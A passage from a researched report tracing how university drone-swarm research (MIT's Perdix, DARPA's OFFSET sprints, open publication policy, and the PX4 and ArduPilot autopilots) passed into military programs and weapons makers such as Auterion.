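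Later totals tend to be broader. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for research, development and testing of AI in 2024, according to Widder and colleagues, but that figure covers everything from image analysis to logistics, so it can't be used to extend Gettinger's series. His figures also don't separate universities from companies. The DCIST award, among the largest in the field, averages $5.4 million a year, or a little over one percent of his 2018 total. By then DARPA was also paying for large demonstrations such as OFFSET, a program for swarms in cities, and had hired Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman to build its test environments.

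## From campus projects to military demonstrations: Perdix and OFFSET

In the 2010s, two American programs brought university work to military test ranges. One produced Perdix, a drone the size of a soda bottle that began as an MIT student project. The Pentagon later flew 103 of them together. The other was DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which paid two defense contractors and a series of smaller teams from 2017 to 2021 to work out how one person could direct up to 250 robots in a city. The university contribution to Perdix was the aircraft itself, while the contribution to OFFSET was mostly software that contractors were supposed to fit into their own systems.

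### A student drone for a flare dispenser

Perdix came out of Beaver Works, a joint program of MIT and Lincoln Laboratory, the defense research center that MIT runs for the Pentagon. Students in the program design, build and test aircraft for outside customers. Tony Tao, one of the students, wrote in *The 550 mph Firefly*, an article for the magazine of MIT's aeronautics department, that the most notable customers were the US Air Force and Navy. An earlier project worked in much the same way. In 2009 and 2010, forty MIT students built a 48-pound unmanned aircraft while researchers from the laboratory's Tactical Defense Systems Group acted as the "customer", MIT News reported. The laboratory planned to use the second version of the aircraft to measure the signals of antennas on the ground.

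Between 2010 and 2012, the Beaver Works students developed a smaller drone. The customer wanted an expendable aircraft that a full-sized plane could release at 30,000 feet and that would fly itself for an hour while monitoring the environment. The preferred launcher was a flare dispenser, which military aircraft use to eject burning decoys that distract heat-seeking missiles. The drone therefore had to fold into a cartridge of about 2 by 2.5 by 7 inches.

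The design is public. *Design and Development of a High-Altitude, In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2012) describes a 220-gram aircraft that can survive an ejection force 300 times that of gravity and then fly for up to 45 minutes at its maximum altitude. John Hansman was Tao's thesis adviser. *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2016) describes the launch sequence. The dispenser fires the drone into the air in a protective case, and a streamer steadies the case and slows it to about 40 meters per second. The case opens, two pairs of wings unfold, and the control flaps on the rear pair engage automatically. The drone then flies off under battery power with a ten-gram payload.

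Most of the difficulty was aerodynamic and mechanical. Air flows differently over very small, slow wings and can separate from the surface, which can make the aircraft hard to control, so the team developed its own wing shapes. Tao (2012), the master's thesis on the drone, covers wind tunnel trials, shock tests and deployment tests. Motherboard reported that the students also dropped drones from balloons.

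The abstracts of these three works describe only one aircraft, which flies, senses and transmits on its own. The students called their drone "Locust", which may mean somebody already had large numbers of drones in mind, though a name is weak evidence.

Environmental monitoring was a real purpose, and Tao's thesis is about making the aircraft good at it, but the specification suited a military customer equally well. Because the drone used a standard flare cartridge, any aircraft with the right dispenser could launch it without modification, and nearly all such aircraft belong to armed forces. The thesis also describes a "mission-reconfigurable payload". A student who worked on the wings could honestly say that the project was about atmospheric sensing, even though the customer had ordered a drone for fighter jets.

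### What a defense laboratory could add

In 2013, after the students showed that the folding aircraft could withstand the launch, the project moved to Lincoln Laboratory, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*. The new sponsor was the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon organization founded in 2012 to find new military uses for existing technology.

Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development center, which lets it do work that a campus laboratory can't. It routinely does classified research, which MIT keeps off its campus. Because it has a standing relationship with its sponsors, its engineers can see sensitive military and company data that most contractors never get. In return, it may not compete with private industry for ordinary contracts, and it leaves mass production to companies. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2024 facts booklet*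 (2024) describes work that runs from fundamental studies to field demonstrations of prototypes and emphasizes passing the results to industry. One institution can therefore take a project through all three research budget categories, from 6.1 to 6.3.

For Perdix, this meant access to military aircraft and permanent staff who could keep improving the design after the students graduated. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* lists the tests. In September 2014, the Air Force Test Pilot School dropped the drones from the flare canisters of F-16 fighters at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The following year, Perdix drones flew 90 missions over land and sea during an exercise in Alaska, including one with a swarm of 20. By the time the fact sheet came out, the office had flown more than 670 of the drones and was on the sixth generation of the design.

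Will Roper, who directed the office, told reporters in September 2016 that anybody could order every part of the drone by part number, according to Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers*. Lincoln Laboratory added a 3D-printed body. Because the parts were commercial, the drone improved as smartphone components did. In Alaska, the team could change the software after a flight and fly the new version the next day.

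The airframe of the sixth-generation Perdix still closely resembled the students' design. Both had a wingspan of 11.8 inches, and the length was 6.5 inches, compared with 6.6 for the students' drone, though the weight had risen from 220 grams to 290. The Pentagon also credits MIT's students with the original design, so there is little doubt that the design moved from a campus to a military program.

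### Who wrote the swarm software

The October 2016 test took place over China Lake, a Navy range in California. Three F/A-18 fighters flying at about six tenths of the speed of sound released 103 drones. The Department of Defense (2017) announcement credited the swarm with "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing" (adjusting when the group loses members). In the Pentagon's video, the drones circle a point at close to 70 miles an hour. Operators called "plays" for the group, such as surveilling a field, rather than steering each drone, and the drones worked out among themselves how to carry out each play. The drones could not change the plays, which made the group's behavior easier to predict.

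The announcement contains no performance measurements, such as how many drones failed or how long the others took to close a gap. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran Duke University's robotics program, told Smithsonian magazine that the test's significance was that the Navy had done it at all, given its aviators' hostility to drones.

Roper described the drones as "sharing one distributed brain", with no leader, because every Perdix communicated with every other. Taken literally, this differs from the local communication that swarm roboticists study. A swarm of 103 drones has 5,253 possible pairs, and Cummings thought that bandwidth set the practical limit on the size of such a swarm. But Roper was explaining the drone to journalists, and "every other" may have meant that messages reached the whole group by passing from neighbor to neighbor.

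Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet identifies who wrote the coordination software. Lincoln Laboratory is the most likely candidate, since its engineers adapted the drone for military use and took part in the test. They had easy access to academic ideas, because MIT had been a partner in both the Army's SWARMS grant and the Air Force's earlier project on cooperating vehicles, and the mathematics was in print. The drones at China Lake may well have used a consensus rule from one of those projects, or the laboratory may have written something simpler. The available records do show that students supplied a small folding aircraft and that the drones became a swarm after the project had left the campus.

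### The thousand drones

The Pentagon wanted to mass-produce Perdix. It announced in January 2017 that the Strategic Capabilities Office was working with the military services to move the drone into existing procurement programs. The office was also working with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon unit that deals with technology companies, to find manufacturers that could copy Lincoln Laboratory's design in batches of up to 1,000. According to the fact sheet, the office wanted companies that could build 1,000 "this year".

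No public record appears to show that a company built the Perdix drones or that a military service adopted them. Roper had told Defense One that the decision on handing Perdix to the Air Force would come at the end of the next fiscal year and would depend on reliability. If the Air Force needed a target found quickly and the drones often failed, he said, Perdix would be a bad match. Nothing public explains what was decided. The services may have quietly bought something similar, since the Pentagon doesn't announce every purchase.

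Beaver Works meanwhile moved on to a faster aircraft. Warwick's *MIT Develops Mach 0.8 Rocket Mini-Drone* calls Perdix one result of the collaboration and describes its successor, Firefly, as a small drone that would launch from tactical aircraft and fly at 80% of the speed of sound. Tao was also on the Firefly team.

The Navy's LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology), which shares only a name with the students' drone, used the Coyote, a drone about a meter long made by the defense industry, so it didn't need a campus to supply the aircraft. Any university contribution to LOCUST would have been in the software, where it is much harder to see from outside. The Coyote seems to have stayed in military use longer than Perdix. In 2022 the Army used it in a desert exercise in Utah that divided drones into four "wolf packs" with different missions, the largest swarm test the Army had conducted,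 according to FLYING's *Army Drone Test Evolves from 'Bee Swarms' to 'Wolf Packs'*. The Coyote may have lasted longer partly because a company was already making it and had an incentive to keep selling it, while Perdix came from a laboratory, which by its nature was looking for someone else to build the product.

### Cadets with eight months to build a swarm

While the Pentagon was looking for manufacturers, DARPA ran a competition, the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, among the three colleges that train officers for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Students in a fourth-year design course started work in September 2016 with little knowledge of swarms and had until April 2017 to develop tactics for attack and defense with small drones. More than 40 students then flew drones against each other for three days at Camp Roberts in California, and the Navy's team won, according to DARPA's *Service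 Academies Swarm Challenge*.

The cadets had help from engineers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm, who developed SCRIMMAGE, a simulator that can model interactions among thousands of aircraft faster than real time. The simulator ran the aircraft's own control software, so a tactic that worked in simulation needed less rewriting before it flew. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) describes how one tactic developed this way, "Greedy Shooter", flew on the academies' aircraft.

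The evidence that swarm software was transferred is stronger here than for Perdix, because Georgia Tech identified both the tactic and the aircraft that used it. However, the software was used in a student contest, where no military service was choosing a weapon. The contest's more lasting effect was probably on the students, who would become officers with some experience of programming a swarm.

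### How OFFSET divided the work

OFFSET was far larger. When the program launched, DARPA wanted at least 100 tactics for groups of more than 100 robots and planned to share successful tactics with the Army and Marine Corps during the program, R&D World reported. By October 2017, the goal had grown to swarms of at least 250 robots, which small infantry units would use to look around corners and into buildings in a city.

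DARPA hired two "swarm systems integrators", Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, a research subsidiary of the defense company Raytheon. Each had to build a complete system with its own robots, a simulator, an interface for the person in charge, and an online library of tactics. DARPA also planned a series of short contracts called sprints. About every six months it would invite proposals on one part of the problem: tactics, autonomy, how people and swarms work together, simulation, or hardware. The winners, called "sprinters", would add their work to one or both of the integrators' systems and try it at the next field experiment. DARPA's *OFFSET "Sprinters" Encouraged to Share Innovative Ideas for Swarm Systems* (2017) invited small businesses, universities and large corporations.

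OFFSET divided a swarm's behavior into layers so that many teams could add pieces to the same system. A commander sets an objective, such as isolating a building. The operator chooses tactics to achieve it, such as placing drones in a ring around the building. Software breaks each tactic into "primitives", simple actions such as flying to a point, and algorithms on the robots carry those out. A university team could improve one algorithm without knowing how the interface worked.

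Engineers from Northrop Grumman traced the layers to swarm experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) call one of those experiments, in which two people controlled fifty drones, a direct predecessor of OFFSET. Timothy Chung led that work before becoming OFFSET's program manager.

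Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was on one of the integrator teams from the beginning. She worked with Raytheon BBN and a smaller company, Smart Information Flow Technologies, on a contract worth up to $7.1 million for the whole team. According to Oregon State University, she was the only principal investigator from a university on either integrator team. Her part was a "swarm interaction grammar" to translate military terms such as flanking into instructions that a swarm can execute. She also wanted operators to be able to communicate with the swarm through speech, gestures, or a belt that vibrates when the swarm has information for them.

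### The sprint contracts

The University of Maryland, for example, received $646,000 for a nine-month sprint. Huan Xu led the team, with Michael Otte, Dinesh Manocha and Ming Lin. The university said that existing surveillance systems used one strategy everywhere and assumed that the environment would not change. The researchers planned to combine several strategies so that parts of the swarm could use different ones in different areas of a city and a person could adjust them. They had six months to develop the methods and three to test them on robots.

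This was about as much per month as Penn's SWARMS grant paid, but the assignment was much more specific. Applicants for the first OFFSET sprint had to design tactics that 50 robots could use to isolate a target within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. Anyone who accepted a sprint contract would have had little doubt about its purpose.

Universities and their laboratories won 14 of the 26 contracts in the first four OFFSET sprints, according to a count of DARPA's announcements, beginning with *OFFSET "Sprinters" to Pursue State-of-the-art Solutions for Second Swarm Sprint* (2018).

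| Sprint | Topics | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | Tactics | Carnegie Mellon, Maryland | Charles River Analytics, Lockheed Martin, SoarTech |
| Second (2018) | Autonomy | Carnegie Mellon, Colorado Boulder, Cornell, Michigan Tech, North Carolina at Charlotte | Corenova, Heron Systems, Siemens |
| Third (2019) | Human-swarm teaming, tactics | Carnegie Mellon, Case Western Reserve, Northwestern | Charles River Analytics, SoarTech |
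| Fourth (2019) | Virtual environments, applications of AI | Buffalo, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Michigan Tech | Charles River Analytics, Siemens, SoarTech, Spatial Integrated Systems |

Carnegie Mellon won a contract in every round, including one for advanced tactics that DARPA announced in April 2019 (DARPA 2019). SoarTech and Charles River Analytics, two companies that earn most of their revenue from research contracts, each won three. Counting contracts overstates the universities' importance in the program, because the two integrators held the largest contracts and decided how the pieces fit together.

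### From two city blocks to eight

The tasks grew with each round. For the third sprint, DARPA (2018) asked for tactics for an urban raid over four city blocks lasting one to two hours. For the fifth, DARPA (2019) increased the scale to eight blocks and four to six hours, with up to 250 robots.

The field experiments began in March 2018 with an indoor rehearsal at the New York Fire Department's training center. The integrators moved to Camp Roberts that October and to Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 2019, where their robots had to find a mock city hall, surround it and secure an object inside. According to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019), Cornell, UNC Charlotte, Michigan Tech's research institute and Heron Systems brought software for swarm autonomy.

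In December 2019, the teams practiced a raid at Camp Shelby, Mississippi. Organizers from a Navy research center placed printed tags resembling simple bar codes around the buildings. A tag could represent a hostile fighter, a bomb, or useful information, and a robot had to find and read it with its camera. Case Western and Northwestern showed ways to direct a swarm by gesture or touch. Carnegie Mellon and SoarTech contributed tactics such as searching and mapping a building. Chung said in DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) that it had been fascinating to watch researchers with no experience of realistic military settings find out why cities are so difficult. The academics who came to supply algorithms also learned which military problems remained unsolved.

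In the fourth outdoor experiment, at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state in 2020, the goal was for one person to control 100 vehicles. Northwestern returned, and Buffalo, Michigan Tech's institute and the Johns Hopkins laboratory also took part, according to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020). The next experiment was cancelled because of the pandemic. Roque's *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November*, a report for the defense publisher Janes, states that DARPA doubled the target to 200 vehicles per operator for the last experiment, at Fort Campbell on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee in November 2021.

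DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists only three sprinters at Fort Campbell: Sentien Robotics, a company with a trailer that launches and recharges drones; the Johns Hopkins laboratory, with fixed-wing aircraft that avoid collisions in tight spaces; and Michigan Tech's institute. Both university entrants are applied research laboratories, and the Johns Hopkins engineers had been flying experimental drone swarms since the early 2000s. The only ordinary university department left was Oregon State's group on the Raytheon team. The others had short contracts, so their absence was to be expected, and some of their software may have remained in the integrators' systems.

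Northrop Grumman's engineers give four examples of outside work built into their system. Three came from companies, including a method by Heron Systems that let robots auction tasks among themselves when they had lost contact with the operator. The fourth, by Michigan Tech's institute and SoarTech, simulated a sensor that sees through walls. Real drones flew around real buildings, but software generated the floor plans and the people inside because the sensor did not yet exist. This suggests that some university contributions were far from anything a soldier could use, though the engineers chose the examples to show variety, so the list doesn't prove that other university work was dropped.

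### One operator and 174 robots

Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots to Fort Campbell: 158 quadcopters, 97 wheeled vehicles and 19 fixed-wing drones that take off vertically. The course was about 300 meters across, with about 45 buildings. In the best run, one operator had 174 robots active at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator drew areas and routes on a map with a mouse and assigned tactics to them, and the software chose which robots to send. In a run with 100 robots, the swarm found 600 of the tagged items in about 20 minutes.

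Raytheon BBN's operator, who wore a virtual reality headset, controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. The team had planned to bring at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183, for reasons it described only as uncontrollable. Neither contractor reached 200 in the experiment, but both showed that one person could command well over 100 robots.

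Northrop Grumman used a crew of 13 or 14 people for 174 robots: the operator who gave the orders, a commander who decided what to do, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff, and a specialist from the company that supplied the radio network. Some were there for safety and would not be needed in combat, but somebody would still have to charge, repair and carry the machines. The operator and commander were also experts in the software, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary soldier could have done the same.

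The robots carried no weapons, but each had a Bluetooth transmitter that stood in for a payload such as a jammer, covering fire or an anti-personnel charge. A tag representing a bomb could switch off a robot that came too near. Northrop Grumman took part mostly in the first phase, reconnaissance, because its ground vehicles could not judge their position precisely enough to go through doors. Taranta and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to robots that lost track of their position or could not get around obstacles.

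Raytheon's team had trouble getting its drones airborne. Brown and Adams (2023) examined the problem at Oregon State in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. The small drones' satellite positions could be off by as much as five meters, so the crew set the vehicles five meters apart, in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately kept small. Drones got in each other's way during takeoff and hovered while they looked for a free path, which drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

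Before the event, Brown and Adams simulated 800 launches on a model of the Fort Campbell site, varying the drones' spacing, their layout, and the number of waves. A honeycomb layout saved ground but made congestion worse. Tighter spacing caused fewer but much longer blockages, so counting blockages alone would have made the worst arrangement look like the best. On November 16, the crew set out 91 vehicles and got 74 of them into action. Most of the drones were back within 15 minutes because a simulated enemy had disabled them, they had finished, or their batteries were low. The commander manually nudged stuck drones.

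This research is useful, and a university did it for a military program with military robots, but it differs greatly from the mathematics of flocking. Both contractors' systems depended on a central component, which swarm robotics tries to avoid. Raytheon's drones planned their own routes on board, but they sent their positions through a cellular base station to a central "dispatcher", which passed them on to the other drones and assigned the tasks. Two drones flying side by side could lose touch if a building stood between one of them and the base station. Northrop Grumman let its robots relay messages directly after its first network failed to scale, but its tactics ran in a single program on the operator's side. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can command the swarm if this program fails, and they planned to move it onto the robots.

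The same engineers write that what they built is "more accurately" a multi-robot system than a swarm in the academic sense. Their survey of earlier work cites Harvard's Kilobots, the subject of a well-known swarm robotics paper, as an example of robots that do not relay messages. The engineers knew about this approach but chose a different network for the military project.

### Looking for a buyer

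Before the final experiment, Roque reported that the two companies still hoped a military service would adopt their work, since DARPA's job ends with a demonstration. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) reports that 35 visitors from across the government, most of them in procurement or research, watched the swarms there. A visitor from an Army weapons center called the demonstration "the art of the possible" and said his center could invest in technology to support the ideas. DARPA had announced no timetable for fielding anything.

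The next step was an Army experiment at Fort Benning, where a soldier would take over from the engineers and judge how close the system was to being usable. Raytheon BBN and Oregon State had a contract to show their swarm there, according to Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution* (2022). The experiment ran for four months and ended in March 2022, according to Thompson (2022), in *AEWE 2022 hones Army modernization advances at Soldier and small unit level*. It was meant to try out promising equipment and help the Army decide what to ask for, so taking part did not guarantee a purchase.

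No order for either system seems to have followed. In March 2023, *OFFSET* (2023), from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), still listed the program as a DARPA project, with a new lead. Northrop Grumman and the government kept the software and offered access on request, so another program could have reused parts of it without buying all of it. The central problem was still unsolved in 2026, when the Pentagon took it up again with a project called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

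## Published papers and open-source code

Anyone who wants the swarm software that Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET has to ask the company or the government for it. University swarm research is usually much easier to get, because researchers publish their papers, often with a video and sometimes with code. A weapons engineer anywhere can use this work without signing a contract or contacting the researchers. In the United States, a government policy called the fundamental research exclusion keeps research that scientists intend to publish largely free of secrecy and export controls.

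### The 1985 directive

The Reagan administration set the policy in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known to specialists as NSDD-189. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, partly from universities, while scientists worried about how far officials would go to stop it. The debate in Washington over limits on scientific communication had begun with a Pentagon advisory report in 1976, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in the magazine Physics Today.

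A 1982 study supported the scientists. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor route.

The directive covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not proprietary research or industrial development, design and production. The products of the research it covers should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency thinks national security requires control, it has to classify the work. It has to consider this before it awards the grant, so a professor knows at the outset whether publication will be possible.

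The directive's protection has an exception for restrictions in other laws, and a commentary from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the text and its cover memo left the administration a loophole. More commonly, researchers lose the exclusion by signing a contract that restricts publication, because the exclusion depends on an intention to publish. The first question in Carnegie Mellon University's *Export Compliance Questions Upon Award* is therefore whether researchers plan to withhold any results. If they do, export control laws may apply, and the project may break the university's own rules.

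Sponsors sometimes ask for such limits even when the work is unclassified. COGR, an association of research universities, published a task force's analysis of 138 awards with restrictive terms. In 105 of them the sponsor proposed limits on publication, and 47 of those used one standard Pentagon clause on the disclosure of information. Most of the others restricted the participation of foreign nationals. The task force collected only problem cases, so its numbers are a poor guide to how common the problem was. Complaints of this kind grew after the attacks of September 2001, and the Pentagon responded. In 2008 its head of acquisition, John Young, told the armed services not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified or a law required it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The guidance in Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021),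 updated in May 2025, still starts from the 1985 definition.

Open publication suits universities because professors need papers for promotion, students need them for their degrees, and many engineering students are foreign and may be barred from restricted projects. It suits the Pentagon because more researchers will take its money, other scientists check the results for free, and any contractor can build on them without negotiating with a university. The Pentagon gives up little by allowing publication, since most of the military value comes later, in design and production work that the directive doesn't cover. However, foreign armed forces can also read the papers.

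### Carnegie Mellon's rule

Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon, a regular winner of OFFSET contracts, gets 42 percent of its research money from the Pentagon and ranks third among universities in Pentagon funding. The university's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars academic departments from doing restricted research, which means any classified work and any project that delays publication by more than six months. The policy applies to research funded by companies as well as by the military. Restricted work counts toward neither a professor's promotion nor a student's degree.

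The university's policy confines such work to "semi-autonomous units" outside the departments, namely the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute. The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development center, like MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Professors can work on restricted projects there as consultants or on formal leave from their departments. *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* (Smith, 2025) reports an Air Force contract worth up to $1.5 billion, mainly for the Software Engineering Institute.

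So one university can publish a swarm algorithm from a department and do secret work on a related problem a few streets away. The rule bars secret work in the departments but doesn't restrict the purpose of their research. A department could accept a contract to design tactics for an urban raid as long as it could publish the results. Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists have debated purpose separately, and distinguished weapons research from other defense research. Widder and colleagues point out that the second category is broad. It included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university itself had not armed it.

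### What an engineer could build from a paper

A typical swarm robotics paper contains the algorithm, its parameter values, a description of the robots and a set of measurements, often with a video. Some researchers also release their code. For example, a group at Zhejiang University in China released software that steers a small drone swarm through a forest.

The Naval Postgraduate School's fifty-drone experiment, the forerunner of OFFSET, is an unusually complete example of published, open-source work. Chung, Clement and colleagues published a description of the system, and they chose cheap, open-source components so that other researchers could build on it. Robohub's *Fifty planes in the air running ROS & Gazebo* (2015) lists the main parts. Each plane was a styrofoam wing about 1.4 meters across. A Pixhawk autopilot board flew it using a modified version of ArduPilot, a free autopilot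 program. A second small computer ran ROS (the Robot Operating System, a free toolkit for robot software) and controlled how the plane acted in the swarm. The planes sent one another their positions and condition, and received commands, over a simple network protocol.

A competent team could buy or download nearly all of this. The averaging rule that drones use to reach agreement can be written in one line. The cadets in DARPA's contest got a swarm flying within eight months, with some expert help.

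A swarm built from published papers and open-source code would still lack most of what makes one useful in war. A paper on coordination rarely provides a radio that resists jamming, a way to navigate when an enemy blocks satellite signals, a warhead, a factory, or tactics that soldiers have tried. Some of these are expensive to develop. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU Selects Three Companies to Provide Solutions* announced that the Pentagon would pay Auterion, ModalAI and Neros to develop prototypes that let an operator keep control of small drones under electronic interference. The Pentagon would have had little reason to pay for this if free software had already solved the problem. Even the OFFSET contractors, who had far more money than any reader working from a journal, had robots that lost track of their own positions.

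With only a published paper, a military engineer could probably build a demonstration that works on a quiet test range. The paper is still useful because the engineer doesn't have to discover which methods work. Academics also publish on some of the harder problems, such as steering drones without satellite navigation. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's drone dilemma* noted that a University of Zurich algorithm for this looks much like an application from the Israeli defense company Elbit. The resemblance doesn't show that Elbit used the algorithm.

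### The autopilot from Zurich

Code is easier to trace than an idea because it has a name, a license and a record of who changed it. The clearest case of transfer through code is PX4, autopilot software that keeps a drone stable and flies it where it is told to go. Any swarm algorithm needs an autopilot to fly each drone.

PX4 began in 2008 at ETH Zurich, Switzerland's federal technology institute, where a master's student named Lorenz Meier wanted to make a drone fly itself by computer vision. According to Auterion, the company Meier later co-founded, nothing suitable existed, so he recruited 14 fellow students to build the electronics and software. The team, which they called Pixhawk, worked for nine months and won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for very small aircraft in 2009.

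The students released their software as open source because they wanted everybody to be able to develop flying robots. Other projects soon adopted MAVLink, the team's format for messages between a drone and the ground. The autopilot took longer because the team scrapped three years of work in 2011 and started again. The new version became PX4, and a manufacturer, 3D Robotics, built and distributed the electronics under the name Pixhawk. Each of the fifty planes that the Naval Postgraduate School flew in 2015 carried a board that originated with the students in Zurich.

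Meier's team released PX4 under a permissive license that lets anyone modify it and sell the result without publishing the changes. ArduPilot uses the stricter GPLv3, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give recipients the source code. PX4 therefore suits a defense company better if it wants to keep its improvements secret. The nonprofit Dronecode Foundation has looked after PX4 and MAVLink since 2014, and in 2017 Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion to build a business on them.

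In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit signed a $2 million deal with Auterion to improve PX4, an open-source software package for drones (Defense One, *US Drones May Soon Run on Open-Source Software*, 2019). Most of the Pentagon's drones then ran on custom software from a handful of contractors, and each upgrade required another slow purchase. With PX4, the Pentagon could take the latest public version at any time and add what it needed. Auterion was to spend a year on the software's security, communications and computer vision. The Army might eventually use PX4 on all its small drones, so that it would no longer depend on any single supplier. Auterion also worked with the Army to put MAVLink, and later PX4, into Blue sUAS, a Pentagon program for small drones. According to Auterion's *The DIU standardizes on PX4 and MAVLink for small commercial drones*, the government was looking for something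 to fill the gap left by Chinese manufacturers.

The Pentagon got ten years of other people's work for very little money, and open-source projects got some benefits in return. Auterion promises to contribute its improvements to open-source projects, and the Dronecode Foundation says the company accounted for about 38 percent of the activity on its projects in 2024. Farmers and rescue services that use PX4 now rely heavily on a company that earns money from armed forces.

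### From a no-weapons policy to swarms

Auterion once had a policy against weapons. In 2024 it announced Skynode S, a small computer and flight controller that lets attack drones reach a target even when an enemy jams their satellite navigation. Around the same time it moved its headquarters to Arlington, Virginia, near the Pentagon.

Romeo Durscher, who was on Auterion's American management team from 2021 to 2023, told Swissinfo that the company had struggled to sell to fire departments and similar customers, and that investors wanted a bigger market. Meier called it a moral obligation to supply liberal democracies that need to defend themselves. Auterion's *Code of ethics* now commits the company not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions and to refuse governments without elections and a free press. By contrast, the *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, a drone hardware maker,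 rules out sales for use in weapons or in military drones.

Vanessa Wood, ETH Zurich's vice president for technology transfer, told Swissinfo that the university does research for the civilian sector and checks in advance whether a project could have military uses that bring it under export controls. But Auterion is a private company, and she said that ETH can't influence its decisions. The university had earlier told Swiss television that the use of the software in war was regrettable and that it had no legal recourse, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*. The Swiss authorities were unsure how the law applied, because open-source software seemed to fall outside export controls, but software with military uses was on a list of goods that the government had banned from export after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

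In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Auterion $50 million to send 33,000 drone kits to Ukraine, according to SOFX's *Auterion Lands $50M US Contract to Supply Skynode Drone Kits to Ukraine* (2025). That September, Auterion (2025) announced Nemyx, software that coordinates attack drones from different manufacturers. Nemyx runs as an app on Auterion's operating system, so a drone that already has the system can join a swarm after a software upgrade. Investors put $130 million into the company the same month, including $25 million with Pentagon backing, according to Orrick's *Auterion Raises $130 Million Series B Financing* (2025).

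*Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a swarm of 20 quadcopters at a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. A month later in Munich, Auterion flew ten drones from three manufacturers, eight to attack and two to watch. In January 2026, at a military range in Florida, a single operator used three drones with armor-piercing warheads to destroy three targets at once, according to Auterion (2026). The operator assigned the targets and authorized the strikes, while the software navigated, held the formation, kept the drones apart and guided each one to its target.

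These accounts come mostly from the company, and the numbers are modest. Meier told Janes that the design can support hundreds of drones, but one OFFSET operator had already directed 174 robots in 2021. Auterion added live warheads and a product with customers. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* that Auterion's joint venture with the Ukrainian company Airlogix was planning in April 2026 to supply Ukraine with thousands of drones that can run Nemyx. Auterion has since announced a German government contract for the joint venture's drones.

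Nemyx's connection to academic swarm robotics is much harder to trace. Auterion's drone software was "largely developed on top of" PX4 and ROS 2, according to ASDNews' *GE Aviation and Auterion Team to Provide All-in-One Hardware* (2019). This links the company's products to PX4's origins as a student project at a public university. But PX4 flies one drone at a time, and Auterion didn't state in its Nemyx announcement where the coordination method came from or whether its code is open. As with Perdix, the origin of the swarm behavior is unclear even though the students' contribution is known.

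In July 2026, engineers from 14 companies met at Auterion's factory in Virginia to test a military version of MAVLink, the message format that the Zurich students wrote. It would let any command system control any maker's cameras, weapons or other payloads. The Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) describes seven working integrations in two days. The new version is compatible with the civilian one, which runs on more than a million vehicles. The same nonprofit is developing the military version in the open as an official dialect of MAVLink.

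### ArduPilot's pledge

ArduPilot began as a hobbyist project that Chris Anderson launched from his basement around 2007, and its developers have tried much harder than Auterion to stay out of war. Under the code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted, they pledge not to knowingly support the weaponization of systems that use their software. They may not modify the code for weapons or help to design or test an armed drone, even when they aren't representing the project, and the project's leaders can expel anyone who does. ArduPilot's guidelines for AI coding assistants now also forbid them to generate code that supports weaponization.

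The pledge binds only the developers. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in June 2025 to attack air bases deep inside Russia, destroying a third of Russia's long-range bombers in an operation called Spider's Web. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that the software handled navigation and let the drones continue along their paths by themselves. Neither account describes the drones coordinating with one another, so on this evidence they were massed drones, not a swarm.

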